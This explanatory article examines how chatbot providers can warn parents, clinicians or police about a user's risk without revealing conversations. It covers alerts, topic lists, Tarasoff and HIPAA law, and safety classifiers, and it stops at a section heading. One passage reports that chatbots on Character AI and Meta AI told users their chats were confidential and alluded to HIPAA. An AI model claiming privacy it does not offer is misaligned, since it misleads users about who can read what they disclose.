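# Oversight of AI conversations that reveals risk but not content

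## What does it mean to reveal a risk but not the conversation?

Oversight that reveals risk but not content lets someone, such as a parent, clinician, regulator or police officer, learn that a chatbot user may be in danger, or may endanger others, without reading what the user wrote. The distinction between risk and content matters because people tell chatbots a great deal. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents overall rated them as more sensitive than email and social media posts. Even so, 47% had discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT.

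The aim of revealing a risk without revealing the content predates chatbots. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) describes a family of methods that let people use information without opening it to misuse. One example is the bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe but nothing else about what is in it.

### One conversation, four outputs

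Suppose Maya, who is 15, opens a chatbot late on a Sunday night for help with chemistry homework. After twenty minutes, she tells it that she told her closest friend she likes girls, that the friend has stopped speaking to her, and that nobody at home knows. She asks whether people at school would notice if she never came back, and says everyone would get on fine without her. The chatbot urges her to talk to an adult and gives her a helpline number. She replies that she was joking and goes back to chemistry.

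The company that runs the chatbot, here called the provider, could make four quite different things out of this.

It could send Maya's mother the full transcript. Her mother would see the hint at suicide in context and could judge for herself whether Maya was joking. She would also learn that her daughter likes girls, which Maya had chosen not to tell her. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. It is often hard to share one fact without sharing others, because they are in the same record or because nobody can trust the one without seeing the rest. For example, a doorman who checks a driver's licence needs only the person's age but also sees their name and address.

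The provider could instead send an alert that identifies one user and the type of concern but includes no transcript. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes notifications of this kind, which give parents "a brief description of the type of safety concern". The mother learns the fact she most needs, but without the transcript she has lost most of her means of judging it.

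A weekly topic list is vaguer. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offers one to parents who supervise a teenager's account. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, parents see up to ten topics from the past seven days, but not the teenager's messages or the assistant's replies, and the teenager can see the topics too. Maya's evening would probably appear as Academics, Relationships, and Health and Well-being. Each topic comes with all its possible sub-topics, whether or not the teenager raised them, so the health entry would mention physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. A question about a sprained ankle would produce the same entry. Maya's mother might start to worry about drugs, which never came up, and would have no particular reason to think of suicide. Meta did not offer the list as a warning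 system, and when it launched the feature, it wrote in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) that it was developing separate alerts for suicide and self-harm.

Last, the provider could publish an anonymous count of the teenage accounts in which it found signs of suicidal thinking that month. This is the simplest kind of aggregate report, which gives counts or summaries covering many users and names none of them. Readers could not identify Maya from it, so they could not help her. The anonymity depends on the size of the group, since a count of one at a school of ninety pupils would lead teachers to guess who it was. The AI company Anthropic built a tool called Clio to summarise how people use its chatbot. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) treats a fact as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

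Parents disagree about which of these they want. Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, showed 24 parents simulated exchanges between children and chatbots and asked how they would want to hear about them. Twenty wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted full transcripts to read afterwards and eight wanted summaries, with many parents asking for more than one. Parents of older children leaned towards alerts and mentioned transcripts less. The researchers did not interview any children, so the study does not show what someone in Maya's position would accept.

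### Private from whom?

Whichever output Maya's mother receives, the conversation itself normally stays on the provider's servers, so calling it "private" means little unless we say who can't read it. Six parties matter. The user writes the words, and the provider stores them. A reviewer works for the provider, reads flagged conversations and decides whether to send a warning. The recipient is the third party who gets the warning. An outside attacker may steal the stored text or find it by accident, and a court may order the provider to hand it over.

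| Output | What the recipient gets | Does a reviewer read the words? | Can an attacker or a court reach the words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every word, with a name | Not necessarily | Yes, through the provider or the recipient's copy |
| Alert | A type of concern, with a name | Often, before the alert goes out | Yes, through the provider |
| Weekly topic list | Broad subjects, with a name | Not necessarily | Yes, through the provider |
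| Anonymous count | A number | Not necessarily | Yes, for as long as the provider keeps the text |

Trask and colleagues distinguish between input privacy and output privacy. Input privacy hides information from whoever processes it. Output privacy stops the recipient from inferring the original information from the result. An ordinary alert offers some output privacy but no input privacy.

Alerts tend to bring in an extra reader. At OpenAI, specially trained reviewers evaluate a self-harm concern before the company notifies a parent, so a stranger may well read the words that Maya's mother never sees. This review makes sense because somebody has to look at the context to judge whether "I was joking" was true before frightening a family. But the reviewer then knows more than the mother does, and someone has to oversee the reviewer. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

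People working for the provider also read conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays outside workers to do so. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the contractors evaluate the model on anonymised conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two users allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were.

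Outsiders sometimes need little skill to access private conversations. Tran and colleagues note that in December 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025 researchers found that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had accidentally shared, some of which contained passport numbers and medical records.

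Leaving the transcript out of a message to a parent does not stop a court from ordering its disclosure. In a copyright suit by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal judge, Sidney Stein, upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million chat logs. OpenAI had offered to find and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, but the court refused, as the ABA Journal reported in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein reasoned that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI and so had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls are secretly recorded. The law firm Pearl Cohen, in *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, lists the safeguards he found adequate: a sample cut down from billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting who could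 see the material. Litigants also seek the chat histories of particular people. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 12 American cases in two years that used chatbot histories as evidence.

### What an alert gives away

An alert without content still discloses something, as a drug-detection dog's alert does. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police may walk such a dog around a lawfully stopped car without any prior suspicion. The Court reasoned that a sniff by a well-trained dog reveals only contraband, in which nobody has a legitimate privacy interest. It contrasted the dog with a thermal imager, which could reveal lawful details inside a house, such as when its owner takes a sauna. Simmons's *The Two Unanswered Questions of Illinois v. Caballes* calls searches like the dog sniff "binary" because they can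 reveal evidence of illegal activity and no other fact. It counts software that searches e-mail for illegal material among the binary techniques then under development.

The case was decided under the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the state and not a chatbot company. But its reasoning about privacy still counts against treating an alert as harmless. The alert about Maya is as narrow as the dog's bark, but it reveals something lawful and intimate that she had kept from her mother. The fact that suicide came up may be the most sensitive information in the conversation.

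A false alert about a conversation also does a different kind of damage from a dog's false alert. The majority in *Caballes* noted that nobody had suggested a dog's false alert, in itself, reveals any legitimate private information. But a false alert about suicide gives a mother a wrong and frightening belief about her child. Justice Souter, dissenting, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and cited a study in which dogs in artificial tests gave false positives 12.5% to 60% of the time.

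The absence of an alert also conveys information. A parent who has signed up for alerts and receives none will take some comfort from that, although OpenAI warns that its notifications "may not identify every concern". A separate ChatGPT feature lets adults nominate a trusted contact, and these users can also infer something from not receiving a notice. ChatGPT tells them when it may notify the contact, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that no conversation goes to human review without such a notice.

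How far a parent should trust an alert, or the lack of one, depends on the system's errors. A safety classifier is a model that scores a message, a conversation or an account for a defined type of danger. The threshold is the score above which the system triggers a review or an alert. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags, and unless it is high, the lack of an alert adds little reassurance. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the system leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually dangerous, and it must be high for a parent to have good reason to believe an alert. The base rate is the share of users or conversations where the danger is present.

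Even a correct alert can disclose more than it states, because the recipient can combine it with what they already know. Maya's mother, for example, may have noticed that the closest friend no longer visits. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell Tech, retells an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party lets slip that the first person whose confession he heard admitted to a murder. Another man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first to confess to him. A guest who hears both remarks learns that the man is a murderer, which neither remark reveals on its own.

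### The norms of the setting

Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, can help judge whether a disclosure like the one to Maya's mother is wrong. She set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), in response to surveillance in public places, which earlier theories of privacy handled badly. On her view, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. A full statement of such a norm specifies five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which it moves. Such conditions include consent, confidentiality, notice and legal compulsion.

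On this view, warning Maya's mother need not sacrifice privacy for safety, because the right norms may allow that flow of information. A contractor who reads the same words to grade the chatbot's answers may be breaching those norms, even if he never learns Maya's name.

It is unclear which setting a chatbot belongs to. Maya might have been writing in a diary, confiding in a friend or talking to a school counsellor, and people expect different things of each. When a new practice has no clear precedent, Nissenbaum's approach is to map the flow of information, then weigh the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In her medical example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine and can endanger others. By the same reasoning, a chatbot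 that reports too readily may lead teenagers to keep quiet. But she also accepts that public health can justify passing on a patient's information against the patient's wishes, so her theory does not always protect Maya's choice to stay silent.

Research has only partly established what users expect. Tran and colleagues gave each respondent 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations, and varied the details. Respondents found the sharing more acceptable when it involved consent, anonymity or the removal of identifying information. Who received the data, and for what purpose, had no detectable effect, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that gives the recipient so much weight. The researchers suggest that people may object to the sharing whoever the recipient is, or may draw distinctions that the scenarios missed. The second explanation is somewhat plausible,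 because the recipients were bodies such as hospitals, insurers and government agencies, and never parents or friends. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of how disabled people think about disclosure to AI assistants, found that participants had detailed norms for the assistant as a confidant but much sparser ones for the company behind it.

So a designer cannot simply look up the norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity "a distant ideal" because laws do not always match the norms people live by, and surveys of individual preferences can miss the collective side of those norms. The theory is most useful as a checklist. Whoever builds an alert has to name the recipient and the condition for sending it, and do the same for the reviewer, because a promise to keep conversations private from parents can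 easily leave the reviewer out.

### Warning about one person, learning about many

Maya's alert and her place in a monthly count may both start from the same classifier, but the alert is meant to warn somebody about a particular person in time to help, while the count is used to learn about a population. It can help show how common suicidal talk is among teenage users, whether it is rising, and whether a new version of the chatbot handles it worse.

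The safeguards for aggregate reports do not carry over to alerts about individuals. Clio enforces a minimum group size by discarding any cluster of conversations that comes from too few accounts, but an alert concerns one person. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output, but an alert is useful only if it depends heavily on what one person wrote. An alert also needs a name and a way to reach someone who cares about that person, so it cannot drop names at the start as an aggregate report can.

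Errors also affect a count differently from a single alert. In a count, a false flag on one account may offset a miss on another, and an analyst who knows how often the classifier errs can correct the total months later. Maya's mother gets one message or none, so an error in her case can't be offset or corrected this way.

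## When do clinicians keep a confidence, and when do they break it?

Therapists had to decide when to disclose a danger confided to them long before chatbot companies faced the same decision, and the companies' rules partly resemble theirs. *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (Nunnelley, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's threshold for telling the police about a user has been compared to the reporting principles for health professionals. The best known of those principles in the United States arose from a 1969 killing in Berkeley.

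### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore told the campus police and wrote to their chief asking for help to have Poddar confined. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked for the letter back, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and stopped the effort to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

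Those are the facts as her parents alleged them, since no trial had taken place when the case reached the California Supreme Court. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the majority held that a therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect that person. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. State law made the therapists immune for failing to confine Poddar, but the parents could sue them for failing to warn. The police owed Tarasoff no such duty, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

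Moore, the therapist, did break the confidence, but the police made their own brief assessment and nobody warned the person in danger. Anyone designing an alert faces the same problem, because a warning is of little use if it goes to someone who misjudges it or can't act on it.

The therapists mainly objected that they could not predict violence. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that such predictions were wrong more often than right. The majority accepted that prediction was difficult and required only ordinary professional skill. It called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He thought psychiatric predictions of violence were inherently unreliable and would not have held anyone liable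 for failing to make one. His objection applies more strongly to software that scans millions of conversations, because even a low error rate produces many needless warnings.

The majority also limited what a therapist may disclose. Patients often voice threats and seldom carry them out, so a therapist should not routinely reveal them. When disclosure is necessary to avert danger, the therapist must disclose discreetly and protect the patient's privacy as far as preventing the harm allows. An alert without a transcript follows the same principle.

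*Tarasoff* would not have covered Maya, the 15-year-old who hinted at suicide while doing her chemistry homework, because she threatened nobody else. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend *Tarasoff* to require warning a patient's parents about a risk of suicide. A therapist who handles that risk carelessly may still face a malpractice claim for breaching a duty to the patient.

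### Fifty versions of the duty

Most states followed California in some form, but they differ on whether therapists must act or are only permitted to. Counting these states is also hard. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) compares a 2012 survey by Griffin Edwards with a 2002 survey by Herbert and colleagues, and *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) gives a more recent count.

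| Survey | Therapist must act | Therapist may act | No duty or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues, 2002 | 27 | 9 | 13 |
| Edwards, 2012 | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| Lior, 2026 | 29 | 17 | 4 |

The two older surveys differ largely in how they classify states such as Alabama and Georgia, where courts had indicated they would follow *Tarasoff* if a suitable case came up. Edwards counted these states as having a duty, and Herbert's team did not.

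California itself has narrowed the rule. Under the statute in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can discharge the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and a law enforcement agency. The legislature later renamed the "duty to warn and protect" a "duty to protect", but said it intended no change of substance, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Specialists still disagree about what the law requires. Johnson and colleagues take it to require warnings to the victim and the police, while *No duty to warn in California* calls the duty to warn "nonexistent" and defends the clinician's freedom to choose another way of protecting the victim. In practice, many therapists have dangerous patients committed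 to hospital, according to San Francisco data that Johnson and colleagues cite.

By contrast, the Texas Supreme Court unanimously refused in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999) to make mental health professionals warn third parties, even of specific threats against someone easy to identify. Under the Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code*, a professional who sees a probability of imminent physical injury may tell medical, mental health or law enforcement personnel, but this exception to confidentiality doesn't mention the person under threat. The legislature has also ruled out reading any such exception as a duty to disclose (Public.Law, *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 611.002*).

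A clinician can therefore be held liable for giving a warning as well as for keeping silent. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist whom a court found liable for breach of confidentiality after he issued a *Tarasoff* warning. Many statutes now protect clinicians who warn, but the kind of danger required varies. Some require an imminent danger and others a serious one, and commentators have taken "imminent" to mean anything from a few days to several months. New York changed its law in January 2013, after the mass shootings in Aurora and Newtown. According to an overview by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), therapists there must now report patients they believe may endanger themselves or others, and the police may remove those patients' guns. Some professionals object that mandatory reporting may discourage people from seeking treatment,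 or make therapists reluctant to take on potentially violent patients.

### What federal privacy rules allow

State law determines whether an American clinician has to give a warning, while federal law determines whether the clinician is allowed to give one and how much it may include. The main federal rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces. They bind "covered entities", meaning health plans, health care clearinghouses and most clinicians.

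The emergency exception in section 164.512(j) of the federal regulations (eCFR) permits a clinician to disclose patient information but does not require it. The clinician must believe in good faith that the disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to somebody's health or safety, and that the recipient, who can be the target of the threat, is reasonably able to prevent or lessen it. Unlike *Tarasoff*, the exception covers danger to the patient, so a therapist could use it to call Maya's mother.

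HHS gives clinicians wide latitude to decide when a threat justifies disclosing a patient's information. In *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, HHS says it will not second-guess a professional's good-faith belief. The clinician also doesn't have to tell the patient at the time of the disclosure. Instead, in *Does HIPAA require a mental health provider to let a patient know*, HHS asks that the clinic's privacy notice include an example of such a disclosure, so that patients know in advance.

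A separate rule limits how much the clinician passes on. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, covered entities must take reasonable steps to limit a disclosure to the minimum that its purpose requires. They must review unusual disclosures case by case. Maya's therapist could tell her mother about the suicidal talk and leave out the quarrel with the friend. The rule does not apply to disclosures that another law requires, or to information that one clinician gives another for treatment. A hospital may let everyone treating a patient see the whole record. Medical practice therefore tends towards sharing more when the recipient is a clinician, because whoever treats the patient needs the context.

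HIPAA also separates content from risk in a way that chatbot designers might find useful. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Information Related to Mental Health* describes psychotherapy notes as a mental health professional's notes documenting or analysing what was said in a counselling session, kept apart from the rest of the record. Diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, test results and progress do not count as psychotherapy notes. With few exceptions, the professional needs the patient's authorisation to share these notes with anyone else, even for treatment. One exception is a serious and imminent threat, when HHS permits the professional to disclose them.

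The division matters most for parents. A parent has no right to a copy of a child's psychotherapy notes but, as HHS explains, can usually see the ordinary record, including the diagnosis and symptoms. The separation protects Maya only if her therapist keeps what she confides out of the ordinary record. If the therapist writes "suicidal thoughts after coming out to a friend" under symptoms, her mother may be entitled to read it.

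HHS's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025) reminded clinics that parents normally have a right to their children's records and made enforcing that right a priority. The right has three exceptions: the law lets the child consent to the care alone, a court directs the care, or the parent agrees that the child and clinician may have a confidential relationship. These exceptions generally apply only to certain kinds of care, such as mental health care. If a clinic treats a 16-year-old for a sexually transmitted infection in a state that lets her consent to that treatment, it may be able to withhold that part of her record from her parents, but not the rest. A clinician may also refuse to recognize a parent as the child's representative after judging that doing so could endanger that particular child.

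State courts have added their own protections. *Abrams v. Jones* (2000), the law firm Horty Springer's summary of a Texas case, describes a father who demanded all of a psychologist's records about his 11-year-old daughter. The state supreme court held that the psychologist could withhold the detailed notes, and that a parent who asks for a child's confidential records must be acting on the child's behalf.

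### A British comparison

British doctors work under a rule closer to that of the permissive American states. In *Confidentiality* (2017), the General Medical Council, which regulates them, allows disclosure without consent when keeping silent would expose others to a risk of death or serious harm. The doctor should normally tell the patient first, unless that is unsafe or impracticable, and should disclose no more than necessary. The leading English case is *W v Egdell* (1990). Lawyers for a man held in a secure hospital for killing five people commissioned a psychiatrist's report on him, then dropped it when it proved unfavourable. The psychiatrist believed the man was still dangerous and sent the report to the hospital anyway, and the Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to do so. English courts have not adopted a general duty like the one in *Tarasoff*.

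Since the House of Lords decided *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), a child under 16 in England who understands a proposed treatment well enough can consent to it, and doctors generally keep such a patient's confidence too. A British doctor seeing Maya would encourage her to tell her mother and would usually respect a refusal, but could tell her mother anyway if Maya was at risk of serious harm. In the United States, whether her mother can see the record depends much more on which state Maya lives in and what kind of care she is getting.

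### How it works with a teenager

Suppose Maya had told a therapist what she typed to the chatbot. Under good practice, the therapist would have explained at the first appointment, weeks earlier, when they must break confidentiality. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, describes this practice and includes cases where a patient may be suicidal or homicidal. Because Maya is a teenager, the therapist would ideally have explained this to her and her mother together. If her mother agreed that the sessions were confidential, HIPAA would limit what she could later demand to see.

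The therapist then sees Maya alone. Her mother might hear that Maya is attending and how treatment is going in general, but not what Maya talks about.

When Maya asks whether anyone would notice if she never came back, the therapist can ask what she means, whether she has thought about killing herself, whether she has a plan and the means, and whether she has tried before. If she says she was joking, the therapist can watch her face, ask again, and compare her answer with last month's. Johnson and colleagues recommend this kind of conversation for threats of violence. They advise the therapist to tell the patient that they are considering a warning, find out whether the threat is sincere, and explain who would be warned.

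If the danger seems real, the therapist tells Maya before telling her mother and gives her some say in how her mother finds out, though not a veto. Maya might tell her mother herself with the therapist in the room, or agree on the words the therapist will use. Her mother then learns that Maya has had suicidal thoughts, how serious they seem, what to watch for, what to lock away and when the next appointment is. She doesn't need to know that Maya likes girls. She can also ask the therapist questions, which she couldn't do with an automated alert, and the therapist can answer many of them without repeating what Maya said.

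If Maya feared violence at home because of her sexuality, the therapist might contact another relative or a crisis service. The therapist can learn of that fear only by asking about it or knowing the family.

Some evidence supports involving the patient. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists reported that a warning helped the relationship or made no difference if they had discussed it with the patient beforehand, but damaged the relationship if they had not. This evidence is weak because it comes from the therapists, who may have skipped the discussion in cases that were already going badly. Even so, talking to the patient first has little downside when the danger is not immediate.

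### Does confidentiality change what people say?

Much of the case for keeping confidences rests on the belief that people will otherwise say less or stay away. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) tested this in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, a randomised trial with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to one of three versions of a recorded visit to a doctor, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention confidentiality.

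A promise of confidentiality, whether complete or conditional, raised the share of students willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to come back from 53% to 67%. Of those who heard the complete promise, 72% were willing to come back, against 62% of those who heard the conditional one. An honest clinician can offer only the conditional promise, but it still did better than no promise. The students were reacting to a recording, so the trial can't show what they would have told a real doctor about a real crisis.

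*Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (Reddy, Fleming and Swain, 2002) examined a harsher policy by surveying 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinics had to tell parents that a girl was seeking prescribed contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections. These girls had already chosen a confidential clinic, so they probably cared more than most about their parents finding out. They were also only predicting their behaviour, and the rule they were asked about would report an ordinary visit. A system that contacts parents only in an emergency should deter fewer teenagers, if they believe it works that way.

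Neither study measured the effect on anyone's safety. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) uses the different dates on which states adopted their laws to estimate that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. Edwards suggests that patients who fear exposure may avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts, and that therapists may avoid dangerous patients.

I would not build a policy on that number.

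People in therapy commit only a small share of all homicides, so their behaviour would have to change a great deal to move the total by 5%. Homicide rates also swung widely in the 1980s and 1990s for other reasons, and a comparison between states can't fully separate their effects from those of the laws. State totals don't show whether any patient stayed away from therapy or kept quiet in it. The estimate also depends on which states count as having a duty, and the surveys above differ on that. The possibility Edwards raises is still serious, because the people a warning system deters don't appear in its records.

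### When the clinician receives the warning

Clinicians receive warnings as well as give them, and many already receive them without the patient's words. A common example is the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire that patients often fill in on a tablet or website before an appointment. The last question asks how often they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The care team sees a total score and a number from 0 to 3 for that answer, and a clinic may set up an alert to a nurse or doctor when that number is high.

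A patient's answer to the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm helps predict suicide attempts. In *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?*, Simon, Rutter and colleagues (2013) followed about 84,000 outpatients. Within a year, 0.4% of those who answered "not at all" attempted suicide, compared with 4% of those who answered "nearly every day". But about 24 out of 25 people who gave the most worrying answer made no recorded attempt, so someone still has to talk to the patient to find out what the answer means.

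Whether clinicians act on a warning depends partly on how it arrives. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide from routine health records. In 596 visits by patients it flagged, the doctor got either a pop-up that interrupted their work or a passive notice in the patient's chart. Doctors decided to screen the patient in 42% of the visits with a pop-up and 4% of those with a passive notice. The trial was too small to show whether the extra screening prevented suicide attempts. Doctors who get too many pop-ups may also start to dismiss them.

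A prompt response does not guarantee a good outcome either. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training vs Usual Care on Self-harm Among Adult Outpatients With Suicidal Ideation*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomised nearly 19,000 adults who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 to usual care, an offer of care management with regular outreach and risk assessment, or an offer of online training in coping skills. Over 18 months, care management did not significantly reduce self-harm compared with usual care, and self-harm was more common in the group offered skills training. Both programmes were low-intensity and offered online, so more intensive help might do better. But the trial is a reason not to judge an alert by whether it reaches a professional.

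Chatbots built for therapy could alert a care team in the same way. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first randomised trial of a fully generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. Users' depressive symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list. However, staff reviewed the chatbot's messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. We can therefore learn little from the result about a system in which the care team sees only an alert.

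A clinic that accepts such alerts has to decide who reads them outside working hours, how quickly that person must call the patient, and what happens if the patient doesn't answer. It also takes on some legal risk, because under *Tarasoff* a therapist is responsible for dangers that professional standards should have led them to recognise, so an unread alert could become evidence against the clinic. A clinician who is told the type of concern but not what was said will often need to ask the patient what happened, or ask the chatbot company for more information.

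### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

Some of the clinical model applies well to chatbots. A chatbot company can explain at the start when it will tell someone else, limit what it passes on, and choose a recipient who can help.

The company does not have the clinician's obligations, though. Therapists need a licence and can lose it. Nunnelley points out that clinicians deciding whether to report also have duties to protect privacy, act in the patient's interest, meet a recognised standard of care and obtain informed consent. None of these applies to a chatbot. Courts have not settled whether its maker owes a duty to protect anyone, although Lior and others have proposed one. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot directly to the public is not normally a covered entity under HIPAA, so the minimum necessary rule and the protection for psychotherapy notes don't apply to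 it.

Users may not realise that companies can share their conversations with chatbots. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, reporters found that chatbots on Character AI and Meta AI told users their chats were confidential and alluded to HIPAA, while the companies' privacy policies allowed them to use the chats for training and marketing and to share them with third parties. A therapist who misled clients about confidentiality in this way would face professional and legal consequences.

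The company also knows far less about the person than a therapist would. Maya's therapist would know her history, her family and how she usually jokes, and would see her again after the call to her mother. A reviewer at the company may have only the flagged conversation, and can't ask Maya what she meant before deciding whether to send the alert.

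## How does software find danger in a conversation, and how often is it wrong?

Before a reviewer can consider whether Maya was joking, software has to pick her conversation out of millions. It usually does this in stages.

Someone first has to define what counts as danger. OpenAI does this in "taxonomies", which *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes as detailed guides to the properties of sensitive conversations and to how ChatGPT should respond. A definition has to specify whether a passing wish to be dead counts, or an attempt ten years ago, or only a current plan.

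People then use the definition to label examples, which developers can use to train or test a classifier. For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) had language models write 1,800 short messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, abuse and violence. Two clinicians labelled each message. The team, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, wrote instructions for an existing large language model and used the labels to check its answers, rather than training a new model.

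The classifier then scores new text, and anything above the threshold goes on to the next stage. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the threshold affects the number of conversations flagged. The study used 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Of the 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the model flagged 576 at least once but only 258 at least three times. At first, clinicians reviewed any conversation that the model had flagged at least once and Ash's own classifier had missed. The team later required three flags because the clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms.

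A high threshold lets more danger through. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting its thresholds.

The last stage is a more careful check. In the Ash app, a fast model picks out any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then decides whether the risk is real. If it is, the app shows the user a banner with crisis resources. Ash can leave this decision to software because a mistaken banner does little harm. OpenAI has a human reviewer check before it alerts a parent, since a mistaken alert does more harm.

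### One message, one conversation or a whole account

Maya asked whether people at school would notice if she never came back. A pupil who was changing schools could ask the same question, and software that scores one message at a time can't distinguish the two. The advantage of this method is that the provider doesn't have to keep the message after scoring it, and a small enough model could run on Maya's own phone.

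Scoring the whole conversation would include the lost friend, the remark that everyone would get on fine without her, and her claim to be joking. The provider would have to hold the text for at least as long as the conversation lasts. The extra context can determine whether the risk is detected. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot recognised the symbols and offered crisis resources.

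Scoring an account's history could show whether Maya had said something similar on three other nights that month, but the provider would have to keep a record linked to her account after each conversation ends. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one way to keep less than the full text. A model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses to guide ChatGPT's replies when a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A summary also gathers a person's worst moments in one place, where a thief or a court could find them more easily than if they were scattered among months of chats about homework.

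### How many users are in danger?

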